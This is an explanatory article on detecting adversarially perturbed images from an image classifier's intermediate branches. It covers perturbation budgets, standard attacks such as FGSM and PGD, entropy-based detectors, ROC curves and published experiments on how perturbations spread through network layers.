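# Detecting adversarially perturbed images from a classifier's intermediate layers, and how detection depends on perturbation size

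## What are a perturbed image, a branch and a detection rate?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Anyone who can compute how the network's output depends on those values can usually find a small, often invisible change to the picture that makes the label wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing this. Some researchers train classifiers that still label the altered picture correctly. Others leave the classifier as it is and build a detector meant to recognise altered pictures, so that a system can refuse them or pass them to a person. One family of detectors uses branches, which are small extra classifiers that engineers attach to the network's middle layers.

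### Perturbed images and the budget ε

A clean image is one that nobody has altered to mislead the classifier. A perturbed image, also called an adversarial example, is a clean image plus a small change computed to make the classifier err. Definitions differ on whether the attack has to succeed. The definition in the 2021 review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, requires the label to change. But Dymond, Stein and Gunn, in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty at inference time for early-exit power saving*, point out that a classifier can still label some perturbed images correctly. If a detector lets one of those through, it has missed a perturbed image, but the miss is harmless because the label is still correct.

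A digital colour picture stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any one of these values may change:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the perturbed one, and i runs over all the values. The left-hand side is the L∞ distance between the two images. The formula doesn't limit how many pixels change, so an attacker may alter every pixel a little.

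An ε of 8/255, a common setting in this field, means eight steps out of 255, or about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale. The largest ε that Dymond and colleagues tried was 0.3, or about 77/255, which is almost ten times as large. Readers need to check the scale before comparing papers, because some authors write "8" for 8/255 and others rescale the pixels. For example, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave ε as 0.007 in a well-known early demonstration. That was the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on the scale its network used, but the same step is about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale.

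Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the simplest of the standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the loss J, the number that training tries to make small, which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓJ, lists for every pixel value how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full budget:

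$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. Take a red value of 153, or 0.600, with ε = 8/255, and suppose the gradient at that point is −0.002. Its sign is −1, so the attack subtracts eight steps and the value drops to 145, or 0.569. A gradient of −5 would have produced exactly the same change. Where the gradient is positive the value rises by eight steps instead, except that a value of 250 stops at 255, since the result has to remain a valid picture.

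Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind, recomputes the gradient before each one, and moves any value that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Ten steps of 2/255 could change a value by 20/255, but with ε at 8/255 the final change is at most 8/255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats FGSM as the one-step version of the same search, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

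The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that gives a picture the label the attacker wants. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies until the picture gets that label. The attack therefore determines the size of the change separately for each picture, so C&W has no fixed ε and usually doesn't fit on a chart of detection against ε. Some of these changes are so small that rounding to whole pixel values can stop them working, so Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as a success only if it still worked after rounding.

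In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested how well people can see these perturbations. They recruited 330 participants through the online platform Prolific. Each participant judged ten bird photographs in five versions (clean, and perturbed with ε at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255), for a total of 50 pictures. The photographs were 224 by 224 pixels and came from a pool of 1,000 covering 200 species. The researchers computed the perturbations against one of two common networks. Participants did poorly at the smaller values of ε, but they recognised a majority of the perturbed pictures at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

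Those conditions made the perturbations easier to notice, because the participants had seen labelled examples of clean and perturbed pictures, knew that some of the pictures were altered, and saw the same bird several times. Someone who glanced at a single picture without warning would probably notice less.

The networks failed at perturbations much smaller than the ones people noticed. In the same paper, a ResNet50 (a widely used design with 50 layers) without defensive training labelled 73.7% of clean bird photographs correctly, but only 0.15% under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, at ε = 1/255. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, the accuracy of the smaller ResNet18 fell from 91.7% on clean images to 39.2% at 1/255, 6.5% at 2/255 and 0.04% at 4/255. An attacker facing an undefended network therefore has little reason to use a visible ε, and a detector that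 works only at 0.1 or 0.3 will mostly catch images that an alert person could have caught unaided.

### Branches

A classifier of this kind is a chain of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called its features, from the previous layer's output. The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which makes the probabilities positive and makes them add up to 1. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

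A branch is a small classifier that reads the features of a middle layer and produces its own probabilities and its own label. Papers also call it an exit or an internal classifier, and they call a network with branches a branched or multi-exit network. Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks*, describe the usual construction: a pooling step, which shrinks the features by summarising neighbouring values, and then a few ordinary layers that end in class probabilities. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the successive blocks of the network and cᵢ is the branch after block i, the branch's output for an image x is

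$$y_i(x) = c_i\big(f_i(f_{i-1}(\cdots f_1(x)))\big)$$

Branches are meant to save computation. Many images are easy to classify, and the features of an early layer may be enough to do it. A network that can stop there skips the remaining layers. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) developed this idea into a general method in *BranchyNet*. They added branches after the 2nd and 37th layers of a 110-layer ResNet.

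Engineers usually train the branches together with the rest of the network. For each training picture they compute the loss at every exit, the final output included, and minimise a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n L_n$$

N is the number of exits, Lₙ the loss at exit n, and wₙ a weight that the engineer picks. Teerapittayanon and colleagues gained about 1% in accuracy on a two-exit version of AlexNet, an early image network, by giving the early branch a weight of 1.0 and the final output 0.3 instead of equal weights. Montello and colleagues also describe a variant that freezes a finished network and trains only the branches. This leaves the final output unchanged, so an engineer can add branches to a network already in service.

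In *DistrEE*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025) added six branches to a slim residual network and trained it on CIFAR-10 with weights between 1 and 1.4. The branches increased computation by 0.88%. The first branch, directly after the first convolutional layer, labelled 47% of test images correctly. The next five reached 66%, 73%, 79%, 87% and 89%, and the final output reached 91%. Early branches are weak classifiers even on clean images, which puts any detector that uses them at a disadvantage.

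### Confidence and entropy

Confidence is the highest class probability that a branch or the final output gives. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over all the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

where p_c is the probability of class c and ln the natural logarithm. (The formula printed in *BranchyNet* lacks the minus sign, which would make every value negative or zero.) With ten classes, three outputs show the range.

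| Output | Confidence | Working | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class at 0.10 | 0.10 | −10 × 0.10 × ln 0.10 | 2.30 |
| One class at 0.55, nine at 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.33 + 1.35 | 1.68 |
| One class at 0.97, nine at 0.0033 | 0.97 | 0.03 + 0.17 | 0.20 |

In the last two rows, the first number in the working comes from the top class and the second from the other nine classes together. High entropy generally goes with low confidence, but entropy can differ between outputs with the same confidence. If the top class has 0.55 and a single rival holds the other 0.45, confidence stays the same while entropy falls from 1.68 to 0.69. Entropy therefore distinguishes an output split between two classes from one spread across many.

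Early stopping relies on this number. In the scheme of Teerapittayanon and colleagues, an image exits at the first branch whose entropy is below a set threshold, and otherwise continues to the next exit. For the first branch of their 110-layer ResNet, they set the threshold at 0.3, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.95 if the other nine classes share the remainder equally. About 41% of CIFAR-10 test images exited at that branch. The network ran 1.9 times as fast as the original, and its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%. On LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, 94% of images exited at the only branch, and the network ran about five times as fast with no loss of accuracy. These networks are now small and old. Montello and colleagues surveyed 65 publications on early exits, covering work up to September 2025, and found the experiments too varied to compare results fairly,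 so there is no agreed current figure for the saving.

A classifier can assign a wrong label with high confidence. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM at ε = 0.25 to attack a network that classified handwritten digits. The network mislabelled 89.4% of the perturbed images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so someone watching only its final output would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

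### Detection rates and false alarms

A detector gives each image a score for how suspicious it looks and flags the image if the score is above a threshold. The entropy at a branch can serve as the score. Suppose such a detector scores ten images. Five are clean, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. Five are perturbed, with scores of 0.6, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.1.

The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of perturbed images that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. Both depend on where the engineer puts the threshold:

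| Threshold | Perturbed images flagged | Clean images flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.7 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% |

A detection rate of 100% doesn't by itself show that a detector is good, because a detector that flags every image also reaches it. Engineers often start by choosing the false positive rate they can accept. If they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of known clean images, the detector will flag about 5% of new clean images, provided these resemble the old ones. Dymond and colleagues moved their threshold through such percentiles and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each one, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

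The area under that curve, the AUROC, summarizes the detector in one number without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The toy set has 25 pairs of one perturbed and one clean image. The perturbed image at 0.6 scores higher than three of the clean images, those at 1.1 and 1.4 score higher than four each, and those at 1.8 and 2.1 score higher than all five. The perturbed image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

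AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can overstate how useful they are because it includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. The toy detector has an AUROC of 0.84, but it finds only two in five perturbed images when no false alarms are allowed.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attack, its ε, and whether the attacker took the detector into account. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish attackers with no knowledge of the detector, with limited knowledge, and with full knowledge of its design and training data. Researchers call an attack "white-box" when the attacker has the classifier's weights, even if the attacker doesn't know that a detector exists.

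Someone who ignores the detector runs FGSM, PGD or C&W on the classifier alone. The resulting images may look suspicious to the detector or may not, since nothing in the attack works towards either outcome. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the detector and tries to mislead it together with the classifier. One way is to search within the same budget ε for an image x′ that makes

$$J(\theta, x', y) - \lambda\, s(x')$$

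as large as possible. The first term rewards a wrong label, s(x′) is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on keeping that score low. If the score is the entropy at a branch, the search favours pictures that the final output mislabels and that also leave the branch confident. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues broke all ten detectors they tested by building new loss functions. An adaptive attacker can always set λ to zero and fall back on the ordinary attack, so a detection rate measured against someone who ignores the detector is best read as the favourable case.

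## How does a small perturbation travel through the layers?

A perturbed image differs from its clean original by at most ε in any pixel value, yet the network gives it a different label. We write hₖ(x) for the features of an image x after block k, where h₀(x) is the pixels themselves. Since the two images are nearly the same at k = 0 but are classified differently at the last layer, the perturbed image's features must start to support the wrong class somewhere in between. If that happens after a classifier branch, the branch still gives the original label and disagrees with the final output. If it happens before the branch, both give a wrong label, and comparing them may not reveal the perturbation.

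One way to follow the change is to measure how far apart the features of the two pictures are, relative to their size:

$$r_k = \frac{\lVert h_k(x') - h_k(x)\rVert}{\lVert h_k(x)\rVert}$$

Suppose a perturbation changes the pixels by 3%, and each of ten blocks multiplies that relative change by 1.4. The change is then 16% after five blocks and 87% after ten. Even with steady growth, the first half of the network would look almost undisturbed. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) similarly hypothesized that perturbed images are easier to tell from normal data in the hidden layers than in the pixels.

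In real networks, the perturbation grows less regularly. *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (2022) measured distances at successive checkpoints under three attacks and found that they mostly rose with depth but sometimes fell from one checkpoint to the next. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) found that the change can be concentrated at a few layer transitions, and its detector relies on this assumption.

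Distance doesn't settle the label, though. Suppose a branch gives each class a score by multiplying the features h by a list of weights, w_a for class a and w_b for class b, and on the clean image class a leads class b by a margin m. If the perturbation changes the features by Δh, class b overtakes class a only when

$$(w_b - w_a)\cdot \Delta h > m$$

A large change in a layer's activations, Δh, does not change the label if it is in an irrelevant direction, but a much smaller change toward another class can. A detector that compares labels therefore needs evidence about the label at each layer, as well as the size of Δh.

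### Labels read from the middle of a network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, collected this evidence. They took a ResNet152 pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They froze its weights and attached a linear probe at each layer. A linear probe is the simplest kind of branch, a single layer that turns the features into one score per class:

$$z_l = W_l\, h_l(x) + b_l$$

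They trained each probe for one pass through CIFAR-10. The network stayed frozen, so a probe could only use class information already in the features.

The researchers then ran 128 attacks at ε = 8/255 against the full classifier, each targeting a chosen wrong class, and recorded the label each probe predicted. On clean images, the probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer. On attacked images, it was only slightly lower, except at the last layers. The average probability of the target class rose only in those last layers. An image of a dog altered so that the classifier labels it a car therefore keeps mostly dog-like features through most of the network.

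In another experiment, the researchers attacked the probes at layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53 in turn, with 512 attacks at the same ε, and measured accuracy at the other layers too. Accuracy fell to 0% at the attacked layer and also dropped at nearby layers, but mostly not beyond them. The researchers describe a rough split into early, middle and late layers, with attacks on one group having little effect on the other two.

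An attack on an early layer spares the later ones, even though they compute everything from the early features. The inequality above suggests a reason. The attack pushes Δh in whatever direction changes the scores of one particular probe, and the blocks that follow may hardly use that direction. This also means that the change under an ordinary attack appears late because the attacker targets the network's final output, not because of a fixed property of the network.

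*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) reached a compatible result without training any probes. It described each image by its features across 18 layers and compared 400 groups, each containing a CIFAR image, its FGSM version, and an image from the class that the network mistook the FGSM version for. The perturbed images lay further from the images of the mistaken class than the unaltered originals did. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) found a more gradual change, with a perturbed image's nearest neighbours belonging to its correct class less often in deeper layers.

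Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw that their finding could be used to flag altered images or to build a classifier that combines the predictions of many layers, and they built the classifier. Of the versions trained without perturbed images, the best also took each picture at several resolutions. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) later tested it independently in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* and found far less robustness. They attacked the combined prediction, so their result doesn't contradict what the probes showed under an attack on the final output, but it suggests that a perturbation of the same size can mislead many layers together when the attacker tries to.

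The probe experiment did not test the proposed warning flag. It reports average accuracy at each layer, which does not give a false positive rate, and the early probes made many mistakes even on clean images.

### Attacks that carry over to other branches

Each probe was trained separately, without affecting the network. In an ordinary branched network, the branches and the network are trained together, which could give them more weaknesses in common. The branches also share weights. Branch 2 uses all the weights that feed branch 1's small classifier, branch 3 uses all those that feed branch 2's, and so on up to the final output.

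Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, set out the attacks that such a network allows. A single attack raises the loss at one exit and ignores the rest. An average attack looks for one perturbed image that raises the mean loss over all N exits:

$$x'_{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J_j(x', y)$$

where J_j is the loss at exit j. They also define a max-average attack, which computes a single attack on every exit in turn and keeps whichever one raises the mean loss most.

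One of their experiments shows that training against attacks on one output protects a nearby output more than a distant one. They used a small network for handwritten digits with two branches and a final output, and trained it on perturbed images that targeted only the final output. They then attacked each branch at ε = 0.3. The network still labelled 98.14% of digits correctly under attacks on the second branch, which is next to the final output, but only 60.50% under attacks on the first branch, which is farther away. One would expect this difference if nearby outputs have similar weak points.

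*NEO-KD* (2023) directly measured how an attack on one exit of a branched network affects the others. Its premise is that such an attack lowers accuracy at every other exit because the exits share so many weights. The test used CIFAR-100 images and a seven-exit version of MSDNet, a network designed for early exits. The researchers kept only the test images that all seven exits labelled correctly when clean. They attacked each exit separately with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 and recorded how often every exit then gave a wrong label. The result is a seven-by-seven map of attack success, whose diagonal shows the success rate at the attacked exit.

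All the networks in the comparison had adversarial training, meaning they were trained on perturbed images with their correct labels. In the network with no further additions, attacking the final exit produced a wrong label there for 80.0% of the images. The same attack produced wrong labels for 35.6% at exit 6, 21.0% at exit 5, and between 15.0% and 17.6% at exits 1 to 4. Attacks on the first exit produced wrong labels at the final exit for only 12.9%. Attacks on the middle exit affected the other exits most broadly, producing wrong labels for 23% to 32% of the images at each of the other six.

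Perturbations do carry over to the early exits, but less than the premise suggests. If the final exit is wrong for 80.0% of the images and exit 1 for 16.4%, then for at least 63% of the images the final exit is wrong while exit 1 is still right. For exit 6, the figure is at least 44%. Most successful attacks on the final output therefore left it in disagreement with the early exits. However, these figures make the early exits look more reliable than they are, because the experiment excluded every image that an exit mislabels without any attack.

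How the exits learn changes the amount of carry-over. One common recipe, self-distillation, trains every branch to reproduce the probabilities of the last exit, which usually improves accuracy on clean images. *NEO-KD* replaces it with two other training signals:

- In neighbour distillation, each exit learns to give a perturbed image the average of the probabilities that it and its adjacent exits give the clean version. Different exits therefore learn from different averages.
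- In orthogonal distillation, each exit learns from its own clean output after the training procedure has deleted most of the wrong classes. With 100 classes and seven exits, each exit keeps the correct class and 14 wrong ones, and no two exits keep the same wrong class. This should make their second choices differ.

The table averages the published maps. The last column divides the success at the other exits by the success at the attacked exit.

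| Training, in addition to adversarial training | Success at the attacked exit | Success at the other exits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 77.2% | 23.7% | 0.31 |
| Self-distillation | 74.6% | 33.4% | 0.45 |
| Neighbour distillation | 65.1% | 22.8% | 0.35 |
| Neighbour and orthogonal distillation | 60.8% | 20.1% | 0.33 |

Self-distillation clearly makes the exits more likely to fail together. With it, an attack on the final exit also gave exit 6 a wrong label for 52.7% of the images, up from 35.6% without it. The advantage of the full *NEO-KD* recipe is less clear, because attacks on it carry over to other exits least often in absolute terms but also succeed less often at the exit they target. Relative to that success, its exits are no more independent than those of the network with plain adversarial training. This hardly matters if the goal is a more robust classifier, but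 a detector that relies on the exits disagreeing after a successful attack gains little from the recipe beyond what plain adversarial training already gives.

In both the probe experiments and the seven-exit experiments, an attack on one output affected nearby outputs much more than distant ones. The two sets of experiments used the same ε but differed in almost everything else, including the number of classes, the type of network and whether it had adversarial training. Neither covered the case most relevant to a detector, an ordinary branched network with jointly trained branches and no defensive training.

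### Vision transformers

Those networks are convolutional, so each layer combines neighbouring values. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists by mixing information between them. An extra list, the CLS token, gathers information about the whole picture, and a classifier head turns that list into class scores.

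Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined ViT-B/16, a standard 12-layer model, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They applied the final classifier head to the CLS token after every layer (the logit lens) and noted the first layer at which the correct class scored highest. They did this for the original model and for versions they had fine-tuned on 10,000 altered ImageNet photographs.

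The study altered its images with Gaussian blur and random noise at three strengths. Although its title uses the word "adversarial", none of these changes were computed to mislead the network, so the study doesn't test attacks. It is still useful background on how a transformer arrives at a label for a degraded image.

Fine-tuning made the correct class emerge in earlier layers, with a larger effect for blur than for noise. All versions of the model began with about the same low probability for the correct class, but those fine-tuned on the strongest alterations gave it a higher probability than the others in the middle-to-late layers. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%. Training on one type of alteration, blur or noise, did not help with the other. Near the end of the network, the representations of a clean image and its blurred copy were about as similar after fine-tuning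 as before, so the researchers found no sign that the model had learned fundamentally different features.

The averages for the first correct layer include only images for which the correct class ranked first at some layer. The logit lens reuses a head trained on the last layer's features, so it may miss class information that earlier layers hold in another form. A branch trained for a middle layer could find the correct class sooner. But whether or not the first few layers of such a model hold this information, a label taken from them is weak evidence of whether anyone has tampered with the image.

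Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) studied real attacks on the same kind of model in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*. They paired 500 clean ImageNet pictures, five from each of 100 classes, with perturbed versions. Their attack altered each picture until its final CLS token resembled that of a randomly chosen picture from another class. They then compared the clean and perturbed CLS tokens at each of the 12 layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

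In layers 0 to 2, the representations of the original and perturbed images stayed very similar. They drifted apart gradually in layers 3 to 8. In layers 9 to 11, their similarity dropped sharply, while the perturbed image's similarity to the target picture rose. Individual patches behaved in much the same way, with 80% to 100% of them keeping a similarity above 0.8 in layers 0 to 2. The sharp drop in the last layers matches the late change that Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw in a convolutional network, where the attack also targeted the end of the network. The attack here limited the overall size of the change instead of setting an ε for each pixel value, so the result can't be placed on a scale of ε.

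The researchers also identified neurons that were important for a perturbed picture but not for its original. The early layers had few of them. Among the top 2% of neurons in each layer, the share that was important only for the perturbed picture reached 60% to 70% in layers 9 to 11, then fell steeply at the very end. Damping the identified neurons in earlier layers restored much of the network's accuracy on perturbed images, bringing it up to 77.8%. The early layers must therefore have already carried the change, in a form that barely affected the overall similarity. A detector that measures the right features might find the change there even though a branch still gives the original label.

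A change in the features doesn't always lead to an error. In one model that describes pictures in words, attacks at 16/255 moved the image features towards the attacker's concept on average, even for pictures whose descriptions never mentioned that concept (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Corrupted but Correct*).

### What leaves a trace and what erases it

Whether a branch's label disagrees with the final one depends mostly on which outputs the attacker targets. PGD run on the final output alone usually leaves the original label in place at branches well before the end, but much less reliably at the branch just before it. *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need* (2023) studied the reverse case, an attack that makes early exits wrong while the final label stays the same. A detector that compares labels would treat such an image as suspicious, even though a network that always runs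 to the end would classify it correctly. The paper concluded that the attack gets harder as a network gains exits, because the exits then depend more on one another.

An average attack also removes the correct label from the early exits. In the *NEO-KD* experiments, 100 steps of PGD against all seven exits together left every exit of the network with plain adversarial training between 16.8% and 19.4% accurate on CIFAR-100. Some of the errors would have occurred without the attack, but the results show that early exits give little protection once they are targeted too. The exits may still disagree with each other, because an average attack rewards any wrong label at any exit. One exit may label the image "wolf" and another "fox". An attacker could avoid this disagreement by pushing every exit towards the same wrong class, though the search would be harder.

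*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes another method, in which Sabour and colleagues targeted the features directly. They chose a layer and a picture of another class, then searched within ε for a change that makes the image's features at that layer resemble those of the other picture. Images reconstructed from the resulting features looked like the other picture. Because every later layer computes its output from the features at the chosen layer, a perfect match would make all later branches give exactly the labels and probabilities that they give to an ordinary clean picture. There would be no disagreement, loss of confidence or unusual features after that point. A search within a small ε achieves only a partial match, and the change may still be detectable in the layers before the chosen one.

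The defender chooses how to train the branches and where to place them. Training them to copy the final output makes them repeat its errors more often, so the usual way of improving their accuracy makes detection harder. Probes added to a frozen network avoid this particular problem. Placement also involves a tradeoff. An early branch has less in common with the final output and is more likely to keep the original label under attack. But it classifies even clean images poorly, as the six-branch network of Peng and colleagues showed, so it would often disagree with the final output even without an attack.

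## Does low confidence in early branches reveal a perturbed image?

A single branch can act as a detector on its own, without comparing its label with any other. The rule is to flag an image x when the entropy of the branch's output is above a threshold:

$$H\big(p_b(x)\big) > \tau_b$$

Here p_b(x) is the list of class probabilities from branch b, and τ_b is a threshold that the engineer sets using clean images, for example the 95th percentile of their entropies. Each branch needs its own threshold because early branches are less certain about most images. *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (2020) also describes separate thresholds for each branch, but for early stopping, and uses a normalised entropy that runs from 0 to 1 for any number of classes.

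A network with early exits already computes this entropy and lets an image exit early when the entropy is low. The detector uses the same value to flag an image as possibly perturbed when the entropy is high, so it adds almost no computation.

Researchers first looked for low confidence in the final output. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) pointed out that attacks that stop when the predicted class has a probability of about 50% are often easy to detect, because clean images usually get a higher top probability. Low confidence in an early branch might also reveal stronger attacks, if the image's features at that depth lay halfway between the correct class and the wrong one.

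### A branched ResNet18 under FGSM

In 2023, Dymond and colleagues studied branch entropy under attack. They attached three evenly spaced branches to a ResNet18 and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data. They weighted the loss at each branch by 0.2 and the loss at the final output by 0.4. The network reached about 95% accuracy. They repeated the training five times from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

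They then perturbed the images with FGSM, varying ε from 0 to 0.3. Their formula takes the gradient of "the objective function of the model", which for this network is the weighted sum of the losses at all four outputs. If they applied this formula as written, the attack pushed every branch towards an error, with the most weight on the final output, so it was a harder test for the early branches than an attack on the final output alone.

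Accuracy fell steeply at all four outputs and had collapsed by ε = 0.3. The later branches were slightly more robust than the earlier ones, so the early branches gave no protection against the perturbations here.

The researchers also plotted histograms of the entropy at each output for clean and perturbed images. The first branch was less prone to overconfidence than the later ones, but its entropies for clean and perturbed images overlapped heavily. The researchers judged that entropy alone is not enough to tell the two apart. They based this on the shape of the histograms and gave no detection rate or AUROC for entropy, so it is unknown how much better than chance an entropy detector would have done.

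The same network also received images from other datasets, including textures and house numbers. Later outputs had low entropy for ordinary CIFAR-10 images much more often than for these, but among high-entropy images the two groups were hard to tell apart. The first branch was confident about many of the texture images, so an early branch can be confident even when an image is unlike its training data.

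For this reason, Dymond and colleagues' system uses entropy only to accept images. If the entropy at a branch is below a threshold, the image exits with that branch's label. Otherwise, the system measures how far the image's features are from those of the training images and rejects the image if the distance is too large. High entropy alone never leads to a rejection, since a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog also produces it. However, because the entropy check comes first, an image that makes a branch confidently wrong exits with the wrong label before the distance check.

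### Clean images with high entropy

Part of the overlap exists because clean images can also get low confidence in early branches. In the 110-layer ResNet of Teerapittayanon and colleagues, 59% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images went past the first branch, and a detector with the same entropy threshold would have flagged all of these as perturbed. Many such images are not difficult for the branch. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018) reports that some images go past the early exits because of low confidence, although the network classifies them correctly.

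To keep false alarms at 5%, the engineer has to set the threshold above the entropy of nearly all these uncertain clean images. Suppose the entropies at a first branch follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.4, centred on 1.0 for clean images and 1.3 for perturbed ones. The threshold is then 1.66, the 95th percentile for clean images. Only 19% of the perturbed images exceed it, even though the AUROC is 0.70.

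This problem is much smaller at later outputs, because they are confident about most clean images and the threshold can be low. But an attacker usually targets the final output, and a strong attack can make that output confident again.

### Strong attacks can restore confidence

Suppose that only two classes have a real chance, the correct class "dog" and the wrong class "cat". An attack gradually reduces the lead of "dog" over "cat" in the scores that enter the softmax:

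| Lead of "dog" over "cat" | Label | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | dog | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 2 | dog | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 0 | tie | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | cat | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| −4 | cat | 0.98 | 0.09 |

Entropy rises until the label changes and falls again if the attack continues. The first and last rows have the same entropy, so no entropy threshold can separate them. An attack that minimizes the perturbation needed to change the label stops just after that point. PGD keeps raising the loss within its budget and can end up in the last row or beyond.

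*Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen et al., 2021) reports this difference at the final output. It compares 500 clean images with images from several attacks, measuring confidence as the gap between the two highest scores before the softmax. The classifier had low confidence in the wrong label after DDN, an attack that searches for a very small change, and high confidence after ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.03.

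They concluded that confidence rises with perturbation strength. But they compared different attacks, which also have different stopping rules, so their results don't show how confidence changes as ε increases for a single attack. Single-step FGSM may not follow the same pattern as PGD as the step size increases.

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, using the final output's confidence to detect four attacks on CIFAR-100. They tested VGG16, a convolutional network, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with an attack budget of 8/255, and counted only attacks that had changed a correct label. DeepFool looks for a change just large enough to move the image into another class. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats small FGSM steps, much as PGD does.

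| Attack | Typical confidence in the wrong label | AUROC, VGG16 | AUROC, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | Low | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| DeepFool | Low | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| BIM | High | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| PGD | High | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The detector performed at or near chance against PGD. The same confidence score was fairly good at finding mistakes on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.87 for VGG16 and 0.90 for the transformer. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly labelled images also accepted 65% of the mistakes for VGG16 and 57% for the transformer.

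The high figures for C&W are not reliable either. Capelli and colleagues attribute the low confidence under C&W and DeepFool to the settings they chose. C&W has a parameter, κ, that sets how far the wrong class must lead before the search stops. Increasing κ makes the error more confident but changes the image somewhat more. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* also describes forcing an attack to produce probabilities typical of clean images. The attack succeeded, but the quality of the perturbed image declined.

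On larger photographs, the class scores gave a weaker signal even for small changes. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to recognise attacks on ImageNet from the class scores alone. It was right for 76% of images under DDN and 61% under C&W, compared with about 50% for guessing. These accuracies are not directly comparable with the AUROCs above, and the data and attack settings also differed. One likely reason for the weaker signal is that a classifier with 1,000 classes is less certain about clean images, which is the same problem that early branches have.

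### Confident errors and unusual features

When a classifier gives a perturbed image a wrong label with high confidence, an entropy detector may miss the perturbation, but a detector that examines the features may find it more easily. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) found such a tradeoff. Its detector records whether each neuron in a classifier's late layers has an activation above a set level, then compares the resulting pattern with stored examples. Perturbed images with confident wrong labels tended to have more abnormal patterns, which made them easier to detect. Images perturbed by DeepFool had less abnormal patterns but also less confident labels.

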